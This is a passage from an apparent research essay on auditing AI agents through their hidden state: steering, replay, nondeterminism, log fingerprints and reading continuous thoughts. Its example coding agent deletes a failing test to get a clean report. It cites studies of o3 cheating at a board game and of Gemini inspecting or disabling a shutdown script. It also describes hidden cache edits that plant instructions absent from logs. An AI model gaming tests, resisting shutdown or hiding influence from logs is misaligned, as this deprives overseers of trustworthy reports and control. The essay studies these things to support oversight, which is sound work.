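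Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea, because the model often restates it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stopped returning. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, fewer than any other kind of sentence needed.

### Steering without understanding

The usual way to edit a vector is activation steering. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the basic recipe. Suppose an inspector wants to change how strongly a coding agent responds to deadlines. The first step is to write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one mentions a deadline, run the model on all of them, and record the activation at one layer. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for pair $i$, the average difference over $N$ pairs gives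 a direction:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

The second step is to add some multiple of it to the activation while the agent works:

$$h^* = h + c\,s.$$

A positive $c$ should make the deadline more prominent, and a negative one less. To remove the direction altogether, the inspector can project it out. If $u$ is $s$ scaled to length 1, then

$$h^* = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

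The third step is to let the agent continue and compare its behaviour with unedited runs.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two prompts with deadlines give $(5, 1)$ and $(7, 4)$, and their partners give $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 4)$. Both differences are $(3, 0)$, so the direction is $s = (3, 0)$. If the agent's current activation is $(6, 2)$, adding $s$ once gives $(9, 2)$ and projecting it out gives $(0, 2)$. The second number, which might carry information about the programming language, stays at 2 either way.

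An inspector can edit the hidden state without knowing what its individual numbers mean. The inspector only has to sort prompts into two piles. Subtracting the hidden states of paired prompts cancels whatever the pair has in common, and the model's later layers already respond to the resulting direction as they learned to in training. But the direction contains everything that differs between the piles. If the prompts with deadlines also sound more irritable, the inspector will steer irritability too.

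Steering normally repeats the addition at every new token, so its effects can build up until the text degenerates. Belitsky and colleagues instead changed the cached keys and values once, at a single position, after the model had read the prompt. Later tokens attend to that position, so one edit influences the whole answer. The researchers wanted to get small models to reason step by step, and the results were mixed. The score of a Llama model with 3 billion weights rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics.

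In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) applied the method to programming style, computing the difference in cached values between 30 pairs of careful and careless code and adding it to the cache of Qwen3-8B. The model's score for defensive habits, such as handling errors, rose from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Putting the examples in the prompt as ordinary text instead raised it to 3.67. Doubling the edit's strength from 1 to 2 improved the score, but at 3 only 20% of the model's programs were valid code. Editing the keys did damage at much lower strengths, because the model rotates keys according to their position, and adding keys from different positions gives a mostly meaningless result.

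Steering can also have unintended effects. When Pustovit steered the same model towards a formal style while it answered factual questions, strengths of up to 0.7 did not reduce its accuracy, but a strength of 2 reduced it from 72.5% to 40.5%. Whether an edit has side effects therefore depends on its strength as well as its direction.

### An edit that the log does not record

Suppose an engineer adds the direction for careful programming to our coding agent's cache at call 60 and leaves the log alone. If $V$ stands for the original cached values, the edited values are

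$$V^* = V + \alpha\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Between calls 61 and 89 the agent draws on $V^*$, so the keys and values that it adds during those calls are also different from what they would have been.

At call 90 someone changes the list of available tools, which forces the server to rebuild the cache. The server rebuilds it from the text and the weights, neither of which contains $\alpha\Delta$, so the edit disappears, along with the changes it caused in the keys and values of the later calls.

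What the agent wrote in the meantime survives, as does any code it saved to disk. If the edit led it to write at call 70 that it would ask before removing any test, that sentence is in the log. The rebuilt cache will contain keys and values for the sentence, which may still affect the decision at call 120. But if the edit had not yet changed any word or action, the agent continues as it would have without the edit.

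An inspector who later replays call 70 will regenerate the unedited state. The logged sentence may then look improbable, and a check with the original seed might show that something outside the log influenced the run, but not what it was. Pustovit argues that no text could produce a cache steered in this way, so the inspector cannot explain it by looking for a missing message. To make the run recomputable again, the engineer has to record the vector, its strength, the layers and positions edited, and the call at which the edit was made.

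Such edits can be made from ordinary text. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes a method that turns written reminders into keys and values and adds them to parts of the cache. The model can then attend to the reminders, although they never appear in the visible transcript. A company could use this to give an agent a standing instruction that customers would not find in the log. If the company's program put the reminders back after every cache rebuild, the instruction would last as long as the company wanted.

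### Do continuous thoughts respond to editing?

Some of a Coconut model's reasoning has no text to edit, so changing its vectors might be the best way to find out what that reasoning does. Two studies tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026), Chang, Bai and colleagues studied models with six continuous thoughts, trained on school mathematics. Removing all six changed 10.7% of the answers. They then edited one early thought without changing its length. Turning it partway towards a thought from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it one small step in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. On average, these edits made the target answer about 2.3 and 2.8 times as probable, respectively.

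Chang and colleagues also used probes to choose the directions in which to nudge the continuous thoughts. One probe was a linear map trained to predict the model's state after a written reasoning step from the corresponding continuous thoughts. Nudging the thoughts towards its predictions raised accuracy on mathematics by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Across all their methods and tests, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. They conclude that continuous thoughts are compressed but faithful versions of reasoning steps.

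In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues call continuous thoughts placeholders. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion weights to reason about logic puzzles, either in writing or with five continuous thoughts. They then gave the models harmful requests and trained probes to distinguish these from harmless ones. They edited the hidden state just enough for a probe to rate a harmful request as harmless, and counted the edit as a success if the model then complied. In another experiment, they swapped the reasoning for one exam question with the reasoning for another.

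| Edit | Effect on continuous thoughts | Effect on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: push along a probe direction | 0% to 9.6% succeeded | 11.9% to 57.9% succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues: swap between questions | 7.8% to 23.1% of answers changed | 52.8% to 74.9% changed |
| Chang and colleagues: swap between questions | 2.5% of answers changed | 95% changed |

The two studies' swap results agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that a model depends heavily on written reasoning and much less on continuous thoughts. Chang and colleagues take their swap as evidence that continuous thoughts transfer a plan from one problem to another, but it changed only one answer in forty, which seems too few to suggest that the thoughts carry much of a plan.

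The two studies disagree about targeted edits, largely because they tested the edits on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for an effect on whether a model refuses a harmful request. Thoughts that a model learned to use for logic puzzles may have nothing to do with refusing, so editing them should have little effect. Chang and colleagues tested models on the kind of problem the models had been trained on, and their most effective edit used the correct answer to choose the direction of the change. Its success shows that information can pass from a continuous thought to the answer, but not that the model's thoughts carried that information before the edit.

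If an edit fails, either the model wasn't using the thought or the inspector edited it the wrong way. Neither study tested anything like an aim that an agent carries through a long job.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive idea that one should find out where a model stores something before trying to change it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

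Causal tracing is a way to locate a fact inside a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. If copying activations from a few layers of the original run into the noisy run restores the probability, those layers apparently carry the fact.

To change a fact, they used methods such as ROME, which alters one matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^*$ the probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

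$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}.$$

The first score is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer. A second measures whether the edit still works when someone rephrases the question. A third measures whether the edit leaves similar subjects alone, so that making the model place Paris in another country does not also move Marseille. Together these scores come close to measuring whether a fact is editable.

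ROME worked at almost every layer tested, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Facts that tracing located at layer 6 were even slightly harder to rewrite there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, because each layer adds its result to a running total.

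*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested whether successfully steering a model through certain attention heads shows that those heads are special. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 heads, selected with probes. Steering 16 random heads the same way did much less, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as retraining that could adjust every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked equally well alone.

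Location can still matter, since *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. But *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most research on editing weights deals with facts, because a fact has a clear subject and a known correct answer. Nobody has a comparable statement to edit for an agent's preference for clean reports.

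These results support half of the case for intervention, since they show that people can change a model without understanding it. They also limit what a successful edit proves. If steering layer 40 stops the coding agent from deleting tests, the company has a useful control, but it hasn't learned that layer 40 contained a wish for a clean report, or that the agent had one. Taking away the agent's permission to delete files would also stop the deletions, without showing why the agent made them.

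### Rerunning the deletion

A branch test avoids the question of location by changing the agent's situation. The server computes new state from the edited log, so the hidden state stays within the range that text can produce. It also works on closed models. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, Gerson and Aditya used it on models that they could reach only through a company's interface. If $m$ records whether a run ended in cheating, the effect of action $A_i$ is

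$$E[m \mid A_0, \ldots, A_i] - E[m \mid A_0, \ldots, A_{i-1}].$$

Gerson and Aditya estimated each average from 20 restarts, with one set starting just before the action and the other just after it. In a board game against a strong opponent, OpenAI's o3 cheated more often after a failed attempt to read the opponent's code, even though the attempt gave it no information. They also let the models buy hints. As hints became more expensive, the most capable models bought fewer and cheated more, which suggests that they were weighing costs against benefits.

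The inspector of the coding agent can restart it at call 119, just before it deletes the test. All the numbers below are invented.

| Change to the log | Deletions in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60% |
| Remove the deadline | 62 | 31% |
| Say that a colleague will review every deletion | 24 | 12% |
| Say that a colleague will review the documentation | 116 | 58% |

Removing the deadline lowers the deletion rate from 60% to 31%, a drop of 29 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. The deadline has no bearing on whether the test is obsolete, so an agent judging only that should have deleted the test about as often without a deadline. Out of every 60 deletions with the deadline, at most 31 would have happened without it, so the chance that the original deletion depended on the deadline is at least 29 in 60, or 48%.

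The promise of a review has an even larger effect, and the note about documentation shows that a new message alone isn't the cause. But an honest agent might also become more cautious if it knew a colleague would check. The inspector can test this with a copy of the project in which the feature has actually been removed. Suppose the agent deletes the test there in 184 of 200 runs without the note about review and 178 with it. Then the prospect of review strongly discourages the deletion in the original project but has little effect when the agent can defend it.

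The inspector should also check what the agent does in the 176 reviewed runs where it keeps the test. If it usually reports the failure, the review may have made it examine the evidence properly. If it usually marks the test as "skip", which also produces a clean report, that would be strong evidence for the less flattering explanation, because the agent would still be pursuing a clean report in a less obvious way. The inspector would have this evidence without interpreting any activations.

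### What else the change may change

Real branch tests are seldom this simple. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems, then told it that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. Its instructions were to allow the shutdown, and it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the others, it did things like inspecting the shutdown script or trying to disable it. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive did.

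A commenter objected that the model might still have seen shutdown as an obstacle to its task but cared more about an explicit order. The objection is fair, because adding an order shows which consideration is stronger, but the weaker one may still be there. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, a promise of review might stop our agent from deleting tests without making it want a clean report any less.

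A strong motive can also hide a weaker one. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors and let it discover that the company's main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material reduced this to 35%, and only removing several possible reasons together reduced it to about 3%. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference while the stronger reasons were present, but it did once they were removed, so testing one change at a time would have made the country seem irrelevant.

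The text before the restart can also preserve the effect of whatever was removed. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint but kept the first part of the reasoning. The more of it they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. If our inspector removes the deadline at call 119, the log still contains 118 calls that the agent wrote under pressure, so the deletion rate of 31% may be higher than if there had never been a deadline.

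Finally, the agent may notice something odd. In 89% of the runs in DeepMind's experiment where the model was instructed to comply but did not, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible evaluation, but their comparison can't account for suspicions it didn't mention. If a note about reviews suddenly appears at call 119, the agent might suspect a trap and keep the test only because it thinks someone is watching.

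The inspector could instead put the note in the project's guidelines, where the agent would read it at call 3, and rerun the job from there. The note would look more natural, and less of the old reasoning would carry over. But the runs would take far more compute and soon diverge. Many would never reach the failing test in the same circumstances, so the inspector would be comparing deletion rates across situations that differ in much more than the note.

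## Does the log really regenerate the state?

The four views differ on how useful regenerated state is, but all assume that an inspector can regenerate it. Yet sending the same prompt to the same model twice often produces two different texts. This happens even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable token.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round after every addition. FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties sends it back to 2,048. As a result,

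$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

Bfloat16, another 16-bit format in wide use, keeps only 8 digits, and the same thing happens there at 256.

To compute one number in an activation, a layer adds up thousands of products. How the processor splits this sum into parts and combines the partial totals depends on the hardware, the software and the amount of work waiting. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) found that the sums mostly run in 32 bits. Most of the error enters when the program rounds a finished result to 16 bits and passes it to the next operation, because a tiny difference in the sum can push the result across a rounding boundary. The error then grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

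### From a rounding error to a different run

A small error changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the scores of the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. The gap was usually large, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1, so the top token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. When the model ran in bfloat16, moving it to another type of processor typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

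For small gaps, the chance of finding one below $x$ is about $0.1x$, and only half of all shifts go in the direction that closes the gap. The chance that a given token changes is therefore about

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003,$$

and the chance that at least one token changes in a text of 1,000 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 95\%.$$

This agrees reasonably well with the results of Cooper and colleagues, who found that models produced different text on at least two of three processor types for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the task.

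After the first changed token, the two runs have different text in context, so they diverge further. A different word at call 12 might lead our coding agent to open another file and never reach the failing test.

### With and without the cache

Recomputing can change a model's output even on the same hardware. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, published in April 2026, Chodavarapu and Xu gave 700 school mathematics problems to LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. On a single processor, they generated each answer once with the key-value cache and once by recomputing everything at each step. They used five seeds and three ways of choosing tokens, which gave 31,500 pairs of answers. Every pair differed somewhere in its first 128 tokens. When they repeated the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic, on 600 problems per model and for 32 tokens, no tokens differed.

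The 32-bit result is convincing, but the 100% figure is less so. In the direct comparison of the two formats, the 16-bit flip rate was only about 1%, and the average KL divergence was about 0.11, compared with about 11 in the main experiment. In the main experiment, most pairs already differed at the first generated token, although both methods had computed identical states from the prompt. Rounding would seldom make them diverge so early, so some other difference between the two set-ups may have contributed.

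Qasim and colleagues got 30 matching tokens from each of their six models, but this is weak evidence about longer runs, because at the rate estimated above, all six would match by chance about 58% of the time. Separately, they found that recomputed keys and values were bit-identical to the originals, and their proof of this assumes that the order of operations stays the same. Chodavarapu and Xu changed that order, so both findings can be right.

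Chodavarapu and Xu copied activations from the cached run into the uncached one. The outputs still diverged, so they inferred that the difference must lie in the cache. This seems to contradict the idea that the cache holds nothing that can't be recomputed from the text. But an uncached run recomputes every activation from the text at the next step, so it would have discarded the copied ones after a single token.

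### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this variation in ordinary text generation to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When there are many requests, each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself, but when there are few, the server splits each sum among several cores so that none sits idle. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, so the result for one customer depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives the same bits every time.

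A Qwen model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

In some models, other people's requests affect the hidden state more directly. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that these sub-networks may have limited capacity, in which case the choice for one token can depend on which other texts the server is processing. The hidden state then depends on more than the log and the weights, even in exact arithmetic, so the entropy argument must include the rest of the batch as an input.

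### What exact replay costs

Thinking Machines solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, it fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. To split 1,000 cached tokens into four parts, a server would normally put 250 in each. The fixed scheme always uses parts of 256, which leaves 232 for the last one. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

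That works only if the inspector uses the same type of processor and software. Computing in 32 bits throughout can produce the same text on different hardware, but Zhu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.2 to 13.1 times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and expands them to 32 just before use. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast reduced the share of problems that diverged between processors to at most 0.51%. Their own method also fixes the order of addition in most of the model's calculations, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. One problem still diverged because of a single tie among the 381,426 tokens on that task. They traced this to an attention calculation that their method does not cover.

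Researchers disagree about how exact a replay has to be. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's answers to medical questions rarely change until the error passes a threshold, so they consider errors below it acceptable. Cooper and colleagues find no safe level of error above zero, because reducing the error tenfold only reduces the number of changed tokens tenfold. Zhu's group counted changed answers, while Cooper's counted changed tokens, many of which would not alter a diagnosis. The token count seems more relevant for an agent, because a changed word in a command can matter as much as a changed conclusion. With LayerCast's typical shift of 0.000018, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens would still have about a 9% chance of diverging.

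*LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that is meant to avoid slowing down every request. It generates text quickly and, only for customers who need it, checks the text against a deterministic recomputation and backs up when the two disagree. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out by experiment how Nvidia's processors round and in what order they add. Their program reproduces the matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so an auditor would not need the original hardware, but the program is much slower.

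Exact replay is already practical in some settings. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for identifying which agent in a group caused a failure, gets bit-exact replays of open models with up to 72 billion weights by rerunning their calls serially with a fixed seed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4, a very large mixture-of-experts model, runs deterministically regardless of the batch. An inspector could therefore demand exact replay from a company that had planned for it, but most existing logs come from servers that weren't set up for it.

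### Feeding the logged tokens back in

An inspector who only wants the hidden state can avoid most of this trouble by feeding in the logged tokens instead of letting the model write the text again. If the log contains "Queens" but the replay would have given "New York City" a slightly higher probability, the replay still continues from "Queens", so the text can't diverge from the log. Each position starts from exactly the same embedding as before, and the remaining error comes from rounding within the layers and from slightly different keys and values at earlier positions.

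This error stays small. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,048 tokens in the ordinary way, then recomputed the last layer's activations from the finished text. A stored number consists of an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For the 128 largest values at the last token, the exponents matched in 99.5% of cases. Mantissa errors increased only moderately with the length of the text.

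This is probably good enough for our inspector, because a probe or activation reader whose verdict changed with errors this small would not be very reliable anyway.

The replay also gives the inspector the model's scores at every token, including the one that committed the agent to deleting the test. If "delete" scored only 0.02 higher than "repair" there, the load on the server could have determined which one the model produced. The nearly even odds of deleting and repairing would then describe the agent's aim better than what it happened to do. A branch test accounts for this because it compares rates over many runs.

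Continuous thoughts lack this protection. A written token pins down the next input exactly, since any small error in the vector disappears when the model settles on the same word. In Coconut, the vector itself is the next input, error included. Let $e_r$ be the size of the difference between the original and the replayed vector after $r$ thoughts. If each step multiplies the existing difference by $a$ and adds a new rounding error $\varepsilon$, then

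$$e_{r+1} = a\,e_r + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $a = 0.5$, the difference never exceeds 0.002. With $a = 1.5$, it is about 0.02 after six thoughts and more than 6 after twenty. The value of $a$ depends on the model. The studies of rounding described above all used written tokens, so they don't show which case is typical.

If the hardware, program and batch stay the same, a replay should produce identical continuous thoughts. Otherwise, it is safest to store the thought vectors in the log. The inspector could then start each step of the replay from the stored vector, just as an ordinary replay starts from the stored word. At the dimensions of the larger Apertus model, each vector takes 16 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, far less than the keys and values for one token.

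### Inputs that the log leaves out

All of this assumes that the inspector has everything the model was given. Cooper and colleagues nearly overlooked one input in their own experiments, the date that the standard Llama 3.2 template inserts into the instructions. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model a different prompt. On runs that spanned two days, this alone made up to 37.6% of problems diverge, which looked just like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

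| Missing from the log | Why it matters | What someone would have to store |
|---|---|---|
| Text added by a template | The replay reads a different prompt | The final sequence of tokens |
| A tool's result | Files and websites change, so running the tool again may give another answer | The result itself |
| Messages that a summary replaced | Earlier calls read the originals | The originals and the summary |
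| Reasoning in encrypted form | Only the provider can open it | A readable copy |
| Noise added to continuous thoughts | New noise gives new thoughts | The random seed |
| Vectors that one model passed to another | No text corresponds to them | The vectors, or all that is needed to replay the sender |
| The weights of a retired model | There is nothing to run | The weights and a working program |

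These gaps occur in existing systems. Bolin documents the summaries and encrypted reasoning in OpenAI's coding agent, and You et al. deliberately add noise to continuous thoughts.

If the model's weights have been retired, the replay can't run, so the inspector knows there is a problem. A wrong date or a missing instruction is harder to detect, because the replay still runs and produces a plausible state that the agent never had. The inspector may get some warning if the replayed model assigns unusually low probability to the logged words, but a small omission might not have that effect.

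### Checking a log against declared weights

A company can make such errors easier to detect by storing fingerprints of the hidden state while the agent runs. In TOPLOC, the server takes the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens and keeps the positions and values of its 128 largest numbers. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. To save space, it encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, so each fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

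A checker later feeds the logged tokens to the declared model, recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Exact equality would be too much to ask, so the check allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ and sets similar limits for the mantissas. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring honest and dishonest runs:

| What the server did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
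|---|---|
| Used the declared model, on various processors and programs | at most 28 |
| Secretly added an instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Used a different model | at least 125 |

The method classified every case in their tests correctly, but they set the limits using some of the same measurements, which makes the result less impressive. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a fair margin. They expect small prompt changes or slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

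People have used the method outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose training relied on text generated by untrusted computers. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the computers' owners did not know which outputs the developers would check. The owners earned rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

Any tolerance also leaves room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found the errors in bfloat16 too large for meaningful guarantees and demonstrated an attack that exploits them. Honest runs can also produce different results. When Karvonen and colleagues ran one mixture-of-experts model in two widely used programs, the results differed about as much as when they deliberately stored the cache in 8 bits instead of 16. They leave the user to decide whether that counts as the same model.

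A match shows that the declared weights would produce roughly this state from this text, but another model may have written the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could have a small, cheap model write the answer, run the large model over the result and submit a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues' seed-based check is meant to catch this substitution. The customers who were charged twice could use both checks to establish which model deleted the test and what it had read. If the weights are secret, the customers would have to rely on an auditor to whom the developer gives access.

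## What is lost when reasoning moves from text into hidden state?

Suppose the coding agent had reasoned in continuous thoughts, so the log held no words between the failing test and the command that deleted it. An inspector with the right records could still regenerate the thoughts, but couldn't read them as text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. How much the inspector would lose depends on how much the written reasoning would have revealed and how well other methods can recover unwritten reasoning.

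### Thoughts that made no difference

It makes sense to check that a model uses a continuous thought before trying to read it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) checks this for Coconut and a later method, CODI. CODI trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to answer after a few continuous thoughts. It also pushes the model's hidden state just before it answers from continuous thoughts towards its state just before it answers from written reasoning. The paper applies both methods to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and to a Llama model with about a billion, always with six continuous thoughts.

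The researchers cut the model's thinking short by inserting the end-of-thought marker early, which forced the model to answer. They looked for the point after which more thinking no longer changed the answer. Two of their three problem sets were logic puzzles about invented creatures, with premises such as "every kerpus is a yumpus", and the third was school arithmetic.

| Type of reasoning | Share needed on logic puzzles | Share needed on arithmetic |
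|---|---|---|
| Coconut's thoughts | 0% to 0.1% | 23% to 69% |
| CODI's thoughts | 0.5% to 4% | 38% to 54% |
| Written steps | 47% to 98% | 91% to 99% |

On the puzzles, the models had nearly always settled on an answer before the first thought. Replacing every thought with an average over many problems changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on arithmetic by between 5.8 and 31.5 points.

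Dilgren and Wiegreffe's findings cast doubt on a popular account of Coconut. Hao and colleagues had seen a model spread its probability over several branches of a puzzle and then concentrate it on one, and interpreted this as a search along many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading branch was the model's final answer all along. They also trained models that could answer either immediately, after continuous thoughts, or after written steps. On the puzzles, answering after continuous thoughts and answering immediately gave scores within 0.4 points of each other, so the good scores in earlier work probably came from the training and not from the thoughts.

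This is only partly reassuring, because a model that settles on its answer before the first thought has still worked it out somewhere, presumably while its layers were processing the prompt, and that work isn't written down either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that one of the puzzle sets can be solved by always moving to whichever creature the prompt mentions most often, so a model could solve it without anything most people would call reasoning.

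### From a vector to a line of arithmetic

On arithmetic the thoughts do matter, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step, the one that normally picks the next word, to a vector that the model never turned into a word. If $h$ is the rescaled vector and $u_v$ is the row of numbers that the model stores for token $v$, the probability of that token is

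$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v \cdot h}}{\sum_w e^{u_w \cdot h}}.$$

Suppose a vector is $h = (2, 1)$ and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows $(3, 1)$ for "30", $(2, 2)$ for "20" and $(1, 0)$ for "plus". The tokens' scores are then 7, 6 and 2, and their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The inspector would read the vector as "30", with "20" as a weaker candidate.

One of the real problems is about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spends on them. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered 70, correctly. Its vectors decode as follows:

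| Position | Among the top ten candidates | Step it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 3 | "whereas", "plus" | |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | 30 | |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

To check more than a thousand problems, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, looking for each number of a known solution among the top ten candidates at an earlier position. For this model, it found the standard solution behind 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised the figure to 65%, and letting the program take numbers straight from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, this last figure was between 65% and 71%. Without the numbers from the question, it fell to between 8% and 17%, because those models' vectors mostly contain results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. To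 test whether the program would find any solution it looked for, the researchers gave it five solutions to unrelated problems. It found one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

Decoding can also help explain a mistake. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The model's vectors contained the $40 of allowance, but it answered 140 instead of 60. It seems to have added the allowance instead of subtracting it.

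This search requires a correct solution to look for. When there isn't one, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess at a step and test the guess by changing the question. In another problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number given out is 10 times what they have together. One of CODI's vectors decoded to 17. That could be 22 − 5, but it could also be 5 + 22 − 10. The two guesses predict different results when someone edits the prompt:

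| Change to the question | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | If the step is 22 − 5 | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

This is a small branch test, with a decoded vector in place of an action, and the result clearly favours 22 − 5. However, the order of the decoded numbers is not a reliable guide to the order in which the model worked, because 39, the sum of the two friends' medals, was already the top decoded number at the position just before 17 appeared. When 5 was changed to 6, the decoded number was 16, as it should have been, but the model's final answer was 400 instead of 380.

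On 460 suitable problems, the method found a complete chain of steps behind 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and behind 67% when each step had to pass all three. Wrong answers had verified chains much less often, by up to 62 percentage points. Moving Coconut to the larger Llama model reduced the share of verified chains by up to 49 points, but model size made little difference for CODI.

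### Steps that fade on harder problems

Carmen's problem takes three steps. The decoded record becomes less complete as solutions get longer. When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's first search found complete solutions for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI, the share fell from 85% to 20%.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied this with a task in which every intermediate result is known. The model receives a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and starts with $s_1 = x_1$. At each step it multiplies by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

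$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

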